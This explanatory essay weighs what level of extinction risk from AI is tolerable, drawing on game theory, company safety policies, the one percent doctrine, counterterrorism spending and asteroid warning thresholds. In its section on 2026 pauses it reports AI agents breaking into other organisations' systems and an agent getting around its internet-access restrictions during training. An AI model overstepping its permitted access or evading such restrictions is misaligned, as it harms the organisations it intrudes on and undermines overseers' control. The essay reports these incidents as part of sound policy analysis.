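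Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also use up part of the risk allowed in future years. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that other people have saved. Suppose an open-weight model adds a 0.05% risk of catastrophe a year for 20 years. A regulator that counts only the year of release would record 0.05%, but the risk over all 20 years is about 1%, which is the tolerable total for a whole year in the example above. The yearly risk may also grow, because people can find ways to make an old model more capable. A fair rule would count the risk from all the later years against the developer's share at the time of release, although the estimate would be very uncertain.

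### Developers abroad and the pressure to race

Extinction would affect every country, but a national regulator controls only the risk from domestic developers. If the world's tolerable total is 1% a year and foreign developers already account for 0.6%, domestic developers can add at most 0.4%. If foreign developers account for 1.2%, the total would exceed the limit even if all domestic development stopped.

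The AI Futures Project would therefore adjust the American target in response to China, tightening it if China regulates its developers and relaxing it if China speeds up. This keeps the target achievable, but a reckless rival could then raise the risk both through its own systems and by leading the United States to relax its target. The project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted development, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and algorithms.

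An international total would avoid this problem if countries could agree on the shares and check that each kept to its own. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them.

Even a developer that fully understands the danger may have a reason to exceed its share. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two competitors racing to launch artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. The first to launch gets nearly all the benefits, while a catastrophe harms both equally. As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose the winner gains 100, the loser gains nothing, and a launch has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each loses 1,000.

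Launch first: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120

Let the rival launch: 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −200

Launching is better by 80, although both competitors would be better off if nobody launched. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 10,000 for each of them, the result would be −1,920 for launching and −2,000 for not launching, still a difference of 80. The size of the catastrophe cancels out because the competitor faces it either way. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe doesn't discourage racing, and that smaller disasters won't either, since they leave the prize intact.

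This depends on the rival launching anyway and being just as dangerous. If waiting lowered the overall chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, perhaps because the rival used the time for safety work, the competitor should wait whenever its loss from a catastrophe would exceed 8,000. Tan contrasts his result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Their model describes the choice before a race begins, while Tan's describes a race in progress, so if both are right, countries should agree on shares before any developer thinks it is about to win.

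Tan suggests two ways to weaken the incentive to race. One is to share the prize. If the winner kept 60 and the loser received 40, launching first would be better by only 16, and an equal split would remove the advantage. The other is to make developers liable for the harm they cause. Tan argues that this would deter them even though nobody could collect after an extinction, because the failures that could cause extinction could also cause lesser disasters. That seems plausible for a developer with a lot to lose, but less so for one that would go bankrupt long before paying for the damage.

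### Whether anyone has set a total

Campos et al. and Caputo et al. both think governments and the public should decide how much risk to accept from AI, but in practice companies make most of these decisions. Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. According to a 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, signatories must set clear and measurable thresholds for each major risk, justify them, and add a margin for error.

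The signatories choose these thresholds themselves, and that requirement doesn't limit the thresholds' sum. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that the Code also accepts risk estimates expressed as descriptions, such as "moderate" or "critical", instead of numbers. A regulator can't add up three companies' "moderate" risks and compare the result with a tolerable total.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Meta came first with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. None combined a probability with a severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't make clear what probability of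 it would be acceptable. Google DeepMind explicitly set no acceptable level for the risk that its systems pursue goals of their own. A company could be more careful in practice than its written policy suggests, but outsiders can't add up the companies' limits unless they are written down.

Some policies do contain numbers. The Future of Life Institute reports that in 2025 xAI aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This is another per-unit limit, so it would still allow almost 50,000 answers to a million such questions. The policy also didn't connect the rate to any particular disaster. The institute found no published safety policy for three large Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

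Stelling and colleagues also found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies allowed them to take competitors' practices into account. Anthropic reserved the right to consider weakening its safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous system without those safeguards, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. That reasoning fails when each additional system adds another chance of catastrophe, as with two systems that could each escape control.

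In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* listed as still unsolved the question of how to measure risk so that its accumulation across the industry is visible. Companies often had no stated way of combining even the different risks from a single system. In August, the AI Futures Project offered its 40% figure as an example for discussion.

American law gives AI companies little reason to be the first to state a maximum risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, California requires large AI developers to publish a safety policy and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. A company that includes a maximum risk in its policy could therefore be fined for exceeding it, and can avoid that liability by leaving the maximum out.

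## How governments and individuals have acted on small probabilities of disaster

Governments, like AI companies, rarely say how probable a disaster must be before they would act. One famous exception is a remark attributed to Dick Cheney, the American vice president in 2001. Two months after the attacks of 11 September, intelligence officials briefed him on a meeting between Osama bin Laden and a Pakistani nuclear scientist. Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...". The journalist Ron Suskind recounts the briefing in his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, and he read the passage aloud in a PBS interview of the same title.

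Suskind has not always described the 1% in the same way. In an interview with Democracy Now!, he said it was the chance that terrorists had already received weapons of mass destruction, which is less likely than their having received help to develop them. If one in ten such collaborations produced a usable weapon, a 1% chance of collaboration would mean a 0.1% chance of a weapon.

### Two readings of the one percent doctrine

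The doctrine could mean that a 1% chance is enough to justify action, or that a government should act as if the 1% were 100%. Suppose a nuclear attack on New York would cost $5 trillion, and some set of measures would halve its probability. At a 1% chance of attack, the measures are worth:

0.01 × 0.5 × $5 trillion = $25 billion

On the first reading, the government should take the measures if they cost less than $25 billion. On the second, they appear to be worth $2.5 trillion, so the government could pay up to a hundred times too much.

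Treating a 1% chance as a certainty also prevents a government from ranking dangers correctly. Suppose a second attack would be just as destructive but has a 20% chance of happening, and the government can afford to address only one of them. It can remove 60% of the first risk, which is worth $30 billion, or half of the second, which is worth $500 billion. If it treats both attacks as certain, those values become $3 trillion and $2.5 trillion, and it wrongly chooses to reduce the first risk.

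Responding to a threat can be dangerous too. If invading a country to stop a weapons programme has a 1% chance of starting a much larger war, a consistent follower of the doctrine would also have to treat that war as certain. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this objection to precautionary rules in general. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he argues that a universal one percent doctrine would forbid so many courses of action, possibly including doing nothing, that it would lead to paralysis.

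Jeremy Waldron, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, gives the Iraq war as an example. Many officials who sincerely believed that Iraq might have weapons of mass destruction would have put the chance well above 1%, perhaps at one in three or one in five. Under the doctrine, that was enough to justify acting, and officials had no reason to weigh the deaths an invasion might cause. The invasion led to tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Waldron also thinks the doctrine would justify torturing a prisoner on the slightest chance that he knew where a bomb was.

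According to City Journal, Sunstein accepts that it can make sense to act against the worst case when nobody can know its probability. But *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which mentions AI as a possible application, warns that eliminating the worst case may impose high costs, create uncertain risks of its own or prevent "miracles". The last objection would apply to a halt to AI that also delayed a cure for ageing.

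Waldron mainly objects that cost-benefit analysis, Sunstein's alternative, gives too little weight to who bears the losses. Poor people can't pay as much to avoid a danger, so a method based on what people will pay gives their lives a lower value. If their lives were valued at half as much as other people's, a disaster would have to be twice as likely to justify spending the same amount to protect them.

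### What counterterrorism spending would have to prevent

In the decade after the September 11 attacks, the United States raised its annual spending on domestic counterterrorism by about $75 billion. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart calculated how many attacks the country would have to expect for that increase to be worthwhile. They used the break-even formula, but counted property damage and economic disruption as well as deaths. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), they assumed that the new measures removed 45% of the risk. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014), they raised this to 50%.

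The table shows how many attacks terrorists would have to carry out if there were no counterterrorism measures. The last column applies the same method to the FBI's counterterrorism budget of about $3 billion, on the generous assumption that it removes 90% of the risk.

| Attack | Loss | Frequency that justifies the extra $75 billion a year | Frequency that justifies the FBI's $3 billion a year |
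|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 a year | 33 a year |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year | 7 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | Two every three years |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | Three every four years | One every 60 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | One every 33 years | One every 1,500 years |

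Mueller and Stewart concluded that the overall increase in US counterterrorism spending was probably too large. In the twelve years after 2001, 54 known cases of Islamist terrorism or plotting in the United States led to 19 American deaths. Mueller and Stewart viewed the FBI's budget more favourably, since some people might find it plausible that an attack on the scale of 11 September would occur once every 60 years.

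A 1% yearly chance of a nuclear attack is 15 times the chance at which the FBI's budget would break even, but only a third of the chance at which the $75 billion would. Cheney's figure could therefore have justified the FBI's budget but not the $75 billion. This assumes that each would work as well against a nuclear bomb as against other attacks.

The table makes the spending look somewhat worse than it is, because each row considers only one kind of attack. Suppose that without any protection there would be a 1% chance of the nuclear attack each year, an attack like 11 September every ten years and a London-style bombing every year. Halving these risks would be worth $25 billion, $10 billion and $2.5 billion a year respectively. The total, $37.5 billion, is still only half of what is spent.

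Islamist terrorists have killed only about six people a year in the United States since 2001, Mueller and Stewart note in *Terrorism and Bathtubs*. They consider the objection that the toll is low because counterterrorism works. They had earlier estimated an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack at about 1 in 3.5 million. For that to reach 1 in 100,000, the level at which they consider a risk unacceptable, terrorists would have to kill more than 3,000 people in the country every year. They argue that the toll would have been much lower than that even if every exposed plot had succeeded. Nobody can count the attacks that security deterred people from planning, but Mueller and Stewart note that there were few plots even in the first months after the 2001 attacks, before most of the new measures were in place.

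A more serious objection is that, for rare, extreme events, even 50 years of data may not show what will happen next year. In Bloomberg's *Stop Telling Me How Dangerous My Bathtub Is*, Justin Fox argues that household accidents are small and unrelated, so their yearly total is stable, whereas a single terrorist attack can kill thousands. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, he compares terrorism to American house prices, which had not fallen nationally for over 50 years before 2006.

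Fox's objection applies to the claim that the real frequency of attacks is lower than the break-even frequencies in the table. It doesn't affect the break-even frequencies themselves, because they don't depend on past attacks. By Mantel and Bryan's standard, 50 years without a nuclear attack by terrorists are compatible with a yearly probability of up to 9%, well above the 3% that would justify the $75 billion. Anyone who thinks the true figure is far lower needs other evidence, such as how hard it is for terrorists to acquire or build a bomb.

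But a higher chance of nuclear terrorism would not justify the way the money was spent. Mueller and Stewart point out that someone worried about a nuclear bomb should spend on preventing nuclear terrorism in particular, not on protecting buildings from small attacks. *The Case for Doing Nothing* (2006), an economist's essay in Cato Unbound, similarly opposed nearly all counterterrorism spending, with a possible exception for nuclear attack.

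Fear is another possible reason to spend more. A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested valuing deaths from terrorism at twice the usual amount. But even doubling every loss in the table would only halve the required frequencies, and 150 Boston-style bombings a year is still implausible. Fear also does harm. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that airport delays caused 500 or more extra road deaths a year by leading people to drive instead of fly.

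The department also used a method that could make probability almost irrelevant. According to Mueller and Stewart, it often scored a possible target out of 80 for vulnerability and consequences and out of 20 for likelihood, then added the scores. A target with 80 points for vulnerability and consequences but no chance of being attacked would rank above one that scored 50 and 20. Multiplying the consequences by the probability would have given the first target a score of zero.

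### A threshold fixed in advance

The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, notifies governments when an asteroid larger than about 10 metres has a more than 1% chance of hitting the Earth. It agreed on this threshold before any asteroid had met it. Space agencies start studying possible deflection missions at the same probability if the asteroid is larger than 50 metres and could hit within 50 years. The recommended threshold for preparations on the ground is 10%, for asteroids larger than 20 metres that could hit within 20 years.

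Each of these thresholds applies to a particular response, unlike Cheney's 1%. Sending a notification or studying a mission costs little, so a 1% chance is enough to justify it. Preparing to evacuate a region is expensive and disruptive, and can usually wait until astronomers know more.

In December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, which early estimates put at 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. By late January 2025, its estimated chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 had passed 1%, so the network notified governments. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, but within a week further observations had reduced it to less than 0.01%. The estimate never reached the 10% threshold for preparations on the ground, and the space agencies had decided to wait for more observations before recommending a mission.

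The estimate tripled and then fell sharply as astronomers narrowed down the asteroid's orbit. If an asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 100 times as wide as the Earth, with every position equally likely, and the Earth is on that line, the chance of a collision is 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 33 Earth-widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. Further observations usually show that the asteroid will miss, and the chance drops to almost zero. This should happen with about 97 out of 100 asteroids that reach 3%, so the false alarm did not show that the threshold was too low.

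After ruling out an impact on Earth, astronomers still gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. They ruled that out too after observations with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026.

Using the same threshold for AI would be harder. Different groups of astronomers calculate an asteroid's path from the same measurements and well-tested physics, so their estimates are usually close. For extinction from AI by 2100, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is below a 1% threshold and the AI experts' 3% is above it, so a government would first have to decide whose estimate to use. It also couldn't assume that decisive evidence would arrive within weeks, as happened with 2024 YR4.

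### Insurance experiments

Individuals can be as inconsistent about small probabilities as governments are. In 1977 Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues published *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, a study of laboratory games in which people could buy insurance against losses that differed in size and probability but had the same expected value. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1,000 and a 1 in 4 chance of losing $4 both have an expected loss of $1.

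Participants tended to buy more insurance against likelier, smaller losses than against less likely, larger ones. Anyone who dislikes large losses should prefer the opposite, since most people can easily absorb a small loss such as $4. Slovic and colleagues suggested that people don't protect themselves against a danger at all if its probability seems too low to worry about.

This result has not held up in every later experiment. In *Insurance Decisions for Low-Probability Losses* (2009), Susan Laury, Melayne McInnes and Todd Swarthout kept the expected loss and the insurer's markup constant, corrected for possible flaws in earlier designs, and found that participants bought more insurance against the less likely losses. They concluded that something other than low probability may explain any tendency to underinsure against catastrophes in real life.

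Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey had participants bid real money in an auction for insurance against a possible loss in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (1993). When the chance of loss was 1%, participants split into those who bid nothing and those who bid far more than the expected loss.

An average would hide this split. Suppose bidders face a 1% chance of losing $40, an expected loss of 40 cents, and half bid nothing while the other half bid 80 cents. The average bid is 40 cents, so the group looks perfectly rational even though nobody bid that amount. If voters split over AI in the same way, moderate public support for safety spending might come from some people who want none and others who want a great deal.

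Together, the three studies suggest that many people ignore some small risks, but not that everyone ignores risks below the same probability. Laury and colleagues' result also makes it doubtful that a low probability alone makes people ignore a risk.

How a risk is presented can affect whether people ignore it. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told some people that the chance of a fatal accident was about 1 in 3.5 million per car trip. They described the same risk to others as about 1 in 100 over a lifetime of some 40,000 trips. In the first group, 10% said they would use seat belts more, compared with 39% in the second. These were stated intentions, which people may not act on.

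Carmen Keller, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher found a similar effect with floods in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (2006). People saw more danger when they were told the risk over a longer period, such as 30 years, than over a single year. A 1% yearly chance of a flood adds up to a 26% chance over 30 years. Similarly, some people might ignore a 1 in 700 yearly risk from AI but worry about a 10% risk by 2100, though the two are the same if the yearly risk stays constant.

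### How an event can change people's response

Suppose someone ignores any danger with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year. They think the yearly chance of a flood at their house is 1 in 2,000, so they don't buy flood insurance. After a flood hits a nearby town, they raise their estimate to 1 in 200 and insure the house. The true risk may hardly have changed, but their estimate is now above their 1 in 1,000 threshold.

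Recent or vivid events come to mind easily, which makes similar events seem more likely. In another of Keller and colleagues' experiments, people who looked at photographs of flooded houses judged the risk of flooding to be higher than people who had not. Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, argues that strong emotion can also make people focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is, so a small risk of catastrophe can provoke an excessive response.

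The same mechanisms may explain why Americans accepted costly measures against terrorism but did much less about climate change. Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, expected Americans to support major climate action only if it seemed cheap or if new information, perhaps from a striking incident, suggested they would benefit fairly soon.

The effect of an event does not always fade. According to the Cato Institute, 58% of Americans were worried just after 11 September that they or a relative might be a victim of terrorism. The share fell to about 40% by the end of 2001 and stayed there for well over a decade, even though few Americans died in later attacks. If some of these people had crossed a threshold, they did not fall back below it during that time.

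Public attention to AI seems to follow incidents more than warnings of extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, but rose in August 2025 when news stories linked chatbots to suicides. In its test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise the public, and messages about extinction had the least.

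These results do not show that the public treats the risk of extinction as zero. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Many of these people may care more about problems that already affect their lives, or see nothing useful they could do.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies' behaviour in 2026 is another test of this explanation. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and announced a month later that it had halted some outside tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its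 internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools.

Estimates of extinction risk, including Hubinger's and the latest AI Impacts results, were also in the news that September, but neither company cited a new estimate as the reason for its pauses. We would expect this if people act more readily in response to an incident than to an estimate.

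But not every precaution followed an incident. According to Reuters, OpenAI said in early August that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "critical" capability level on the company's own scale. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Because OpenAI had defined that level beforehand, its pause is more like the asteroid network's notification than like buying insurance after a flood.

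An incident can also be a good reason to pause, apart from any fear it causes, because it is evidence about the risk. Suppose a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and thinks a break-in like the one in July is five times as likely if its systems are on course to cause a catastrophe as if they are not. Its estimate should then rise to about 9%, by the odds calculation used earlier for pooled forecasts. A new survey median might provide much less evidence, particularly to a company whose staff already know the arguments behind it.

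An incident can also reveal a particular fault, so a company can pause work to fix it and then resume. OpenAI said it would resume the work it stopped in September once it was confident in additional safeguards. Engineers can't work out what to repair from an estimate of 10%. Companies may also pause because of legal liability, bad publicity or the threat of regulation, since a break-in at another company, unlike a higher probability estimate, creates a victim who can complain.

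The pauses are therefore weak evidence about how companies deal with small probabilities. They were also short, and a company might stop some work for two weeks at a probability far too low to justify a ten-year halt. A company that waits for an incident before pausing is relying on its systems to fail in a small way before they fail catastrophically. Under its threshold, the asteroid network can notify governments of a dangerous asteroid without waiting for a smaller one to hit.

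## Whether the lowest estimates still justify action

Advocates of precautions against AI sometimes argue that even sceptics' estimates are high enough to justify them. Some sceptics agree. In Rosenberg and colleagues' adversarial collaboration, one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. But the lowest published figures are far below 1%.

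### Where the low figures come from

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Participants often argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult. The question counted a catastrophe as extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people survived, and several teams pointed out that remote populations are larger than that and would be no threat to an AI. Some forecasters also expected governments to regulate AI successfully, so their low figures already assume some precautions.

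The sceptics in the later collaboration, whose median estimate was 0.12%, still gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned participants. They tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

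Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and one of the best-known sceptics, tends to compare the risk with other dangers instead of giving a number. PauseAI, a campaign group, lists his estimate as "less likely than an asteroid". If he meant an asteroid that would end human life, and the chance of one is about 1 in a billion a year, his estimate of the risk from AI by 2100 is below 1 in 13 million. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him more recently as saying that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The tournament's superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. If "a lot less likely" means a tenth as likely, the risk from AI is 0.4%, about the same as the superforecasters' own figure for extinction from AI. LeCun's newer comparison is therefore compatible with a much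 higher risk than his older one.

Reference classes can support either low or high estimates. Freitas-Groff used each kind of past event to calculate an average chance of extinction over fifty years.

| Comparison | Average chance of extinction over 50 years |
|---|---|
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% |
| AI systems so far, extrapolated from their worst incidents | 0.07% |
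| Products with serious defects | 2.3% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| Arrival of a much more capable species | 6.7% |

These averages depend heavily on what counts as a comparable event. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived. Humans are the only one of the eight great ape species to have caused such extinctions, so counting the arrival of all eight lowers the average to 6%. Counting all 450 primate species lowers it to 0.1%. For inventions, Freitas-Groff used a statistical rule in which, after n harmless inventions, the next has a 0.5/(n + 1) chance of causing extinction. Counting seven past inventions as threatening gives 6%, and counting eighty gives 0.6%.

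A sceptic has to rely almost entirely on the known threats to reach an estimate near 0.01%. Freitas-Groff thinks AI is probably more dangerous than those threats because it could pursue its own goals, though he grants that it may also be more speculative.

The lowest estimate in a formal study, 0.002% to 0.006% over a century, covers only non-existential AI risks. Herzog (2024), who made the estimate in *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?*, calls these risks "normal" and says that the probability of extinction could be significantly higher. He derived the range from projections of American productivity growth, which his model links to how intensively people use AI. He used no data on harm from AI.

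Herzog then multiplied the probabilities by the value of every life on Earth, at $9 million each, and got an expected cost of $1.44 trillion to $4.32 trillion. This treats a "normal" disaster as killing everyone, which contradicts his definition. He would still prohibit applications that pose an existential risk. His 0.006% is therefore not an estimate of extinction risk, but it can be used to test what would follow from an estimate that low.

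### Three low estimates against each bar

The table spreads each risk evenly over its period and assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone. The rows for particular measures use the break-even probabilities from the earlier table of American measures. Those probabilities count only living Americans and assume that protection lasts until 2100.

| Bar | 0.4% by 2100 | 0.01% by 2100 | 0.006% in a century |
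|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's tolerability limit, 1 in 10,000 a year | Below | Below | Below |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level, 1 in a million a year | 54 times too high | Slightly too high | Below |
| Russell's limit, 1 in 100 million a year | 5,400 times too high | 135 times too high | 60 times too high |
| Compton's reported limit, three in a million in total | 1,300 times too high | 33 times too high | 20 times too high |
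| HSE's limit for 50 deaths, extended with a = 1 | 44 million times too high | 1.1 million times too high | 490,000 times too high |
| Chance constraint of 0.5% in total | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Safety research, break-even at 0.03% | Worth funding | Too expensive | Too expensive |
| Mandatory audits, 0.07% | Worth funding | Too expensive | Too expensive |
| Computing power for safety, 0.1% | Worth funding | Too expensive | Too expensive |
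| Broad programme, 0.45% | Slightly too expensive | Too expensive | Too expensive |
| Six-month delay, 1.9% | Too expensive | Too expensive | Too expensive |
| Ten-year halt, 7.4% | Too expensive | Too expensive | Too expensive |

At a 0.4% probability of catastrophe, the broad programme would also be worth funding if it removed 22.5% of the risk instead of the assumed 20%. At 0.01%, even the research fails the cost-benefit test. That estimate clearly exceeds only three of the standards, Russell's, Compton's and the extended HSE line, and all three are weakly justified.

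At 0.006% a century, each person's yearly risk of death is about 6 in 10 million, which HSE would call broadly acceptable. But across 8.2 billion people, it amounts to about 4,900 expected deaths a year, more than thirty times the toll Noetel gives for commercial flying. If the whole risk fell within ten years, the yearly risk would be 1 in 167,000, six times HSE's broadly acceptable level.

### Whether such numbers can guide policy

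Narayanan and Kapoor object to using any of these estimates in a policy calculation. In their view, a forecaster can convince a doubter by pointing to similar past events, a reliable theory or a good track record, and none of these is available for extinction from AI. Car insurers have records of similar drivers, and scientists can work out how often large asteroids hit from thousands of small impacts and well-understood physics. Narayanan and Kapoor think we have no comparable evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

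Their argument about track records bears most directly on low estimates. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, but the second never gives a figure below 1%, and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A good record on everyday questions therefore can't show whether a 1% estimate of extinction is far too high. It can't confirm very low estimates either. If someone says one in a million when the truth is 1 in 10,000, it would typically take thousands of forecasts before an event exposed the mistake.

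In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson replies that governments have long regulated risks they couldn't quantify precisely, including pandemics and genetic modification. He also rejects the claim that history offers no guide. He would break extinction into steps, such as building superhuman AI, failing to align it with human interests, and being displaced by it. Each step has partial precedents, from AI systems that found destructive shortcuts to native animals wiped out by invasive species. Multiplying the steps' estimated probabilities gives an overall estimate.

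Freitas-Groff's work suggests that each side is partly right. He found relevant precedents, but they led to estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined them. That range is a good reason not to treat the risk as zero, but it is too wide to determine which of the six measures are worth their cost, because all six thresholds fall within it.

Tokson's other proposal is maximin, which, like minimax, judges each policy by its worst outcome. He would apply it only where the risk of catastrophe is "nontrivial", so someone still has to judge whether 0.01% is trivial. He relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave a probability of at least 10%. If he means the 2023 survey, that figure is too high for its general question, to which the median answer was 5%. Either way, his argument starts from high estimates, so it doesn't show that low ones justify regulation.

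The two sides also disagree about legitimacy. Tokson objects that Narayanan and Kapoor's principle against restricting freedom based on contestable beliefs would invalidate a large share of existing law. His objection works against the principle as they state it, but less well against their narrower point that more burdensome restrictions need stronger justification.

Narayanan and Kapoor examine only why forecasters might overestimate the risk, because advocates of restrictions were relying on high estimates. They add that if people argued for restrictions from low estimates, possible underestimation would deserve the same scrutiny. Anyone who defends a restriction by saying that even sceptics' estimates are high enough is arguing this way, and should ask whether those estimates are too low as well as whether they are too high.

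### Which sceptics the argument reaches

People who give a low probability are the easiest to persuade. If they accept 0.4% and the assumptions about cost and effectiveness, they should fund the research. The tournament's superforecasters seem to have had some sympathy with this view. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent extinction, they gave the largest share to AI. But the question required them to divide the money, so their answer doesn't show that they thought the work was worth its cost.

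People who refuse to give a number may also favour action. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the chance of extinction is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. She had nevertheless signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. Hinton, who gives a number, also calls such estimates wild guesses, according to Axios.

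Someone who refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to pay for research. If the research costs $29 per person and would remove 1% of the risk, rejecting it on cost-benefit grounds implies that the probability of catastrophe is below 0.03%. Narayanan and Kapoor can avoid this conclusion by denying that governments should make the decision that way. But they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, so their objection doesn't rule out a charity funding safety research based on an uncertain estimate of 0.4%. They also support public policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A requirement to report break-ins by AI agents might qualify, since it would also help against ordinary cybercrime.

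The argument fails against people who doubt that the measures would work. LeCun has compared worrying today about how to align superhuman AI to worrying in 1920 about the safety of jet engines. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as expecting AI to become safe through gradual refinement, as cars and planes did, with mistakes that may hurt some people but won't wipe out humanity. If he is right, research on designs that don't exist yet may remove almost none of the risk. But his comparison assumes that humanity will survive the early mistakes, which people who fear extinction dispute. Refinement also takes work, so the analogy supports testing present systems and studying their failures.

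People who doubt the danger often doubt the measures too. Suppose one person puts the risk at 10% and expects the research to remove 1% of it, which makes the research worth $10,000 to each American. Another puts the risk at 0.1% because they think advanced AI is far off, and for the same reason expects present research to remove only 0.01% of the risk. By these estimates, the research is worth only $1 to each American, less than its $29 cost, even though 0.1% is above the research's usual threshold. But someone who thinks extinction is unlikely because humans are hard to kill off could still expect the research to remove a good share of the remaining risk.

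Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk. If so, no probability of extinction could justify them on safety grounds. A commenter on their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it.

### What an estimate of 0.01% commits someone to

At $10 million per life, eliminating a 0.01% risk of extinction would be worth $1,000 to each living American, or $340 billion in total. Reducing that risk by a hundredth would be worth $3.4 billion. A sceptic who thinks safety research could achieve that reduction should be willing to spend about $340 million a year for ten years, but not $1 billion a year.

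Sharing the bill with other countries makes the larger programme easier to justify. At Herzog's $9 million per life, removing a hundredth of the risk would be worth $72 billion to the world, seven times what the programme costs. But $9 million is high for most countries, and at $1 million per life, the bottom of the range Herzog cites, the same reduction would be worth $8 billion, slightly less than the cost. A sceptic with a fixed budget might also find better uses for the money. On Chevalier's rough estimate, American spending on asteroids bought about forty times as much protection per dollar as this research would at a 0.01% risk.

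The same sceptic has no reason to support a six-month delay, which would need a probability 190 times higher, or a ten-year halt, which would need one 740 times higher. But if a thousand future generations count as much as the present one, the halt breaks even at a probability of 0.0074%, and the sceptic should support it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, which holds that an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely God's existence is. Their warning applies to a halt justified only by counting people in the distant future, but not to the smaller research budget, whose benefits to people already alive justify its cost.

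An estimate of 0.01% can also justify paying for evidence. Suppose the estimate reflects a 1 in 2,000 chance that we live in a world where AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction, and that otherwise there is no danger. Halting development in the dangerous world would be worth $630,000 to each American, so finding out in time to do so would be worth up to 1/2,000 of that, or $315 each. The $29 research programme would then be worthwhile if it had a 1 in 10 chance of settling the question. A sceptic who thought the risk was 0.01% in every plausible world would gain nothing from the research.

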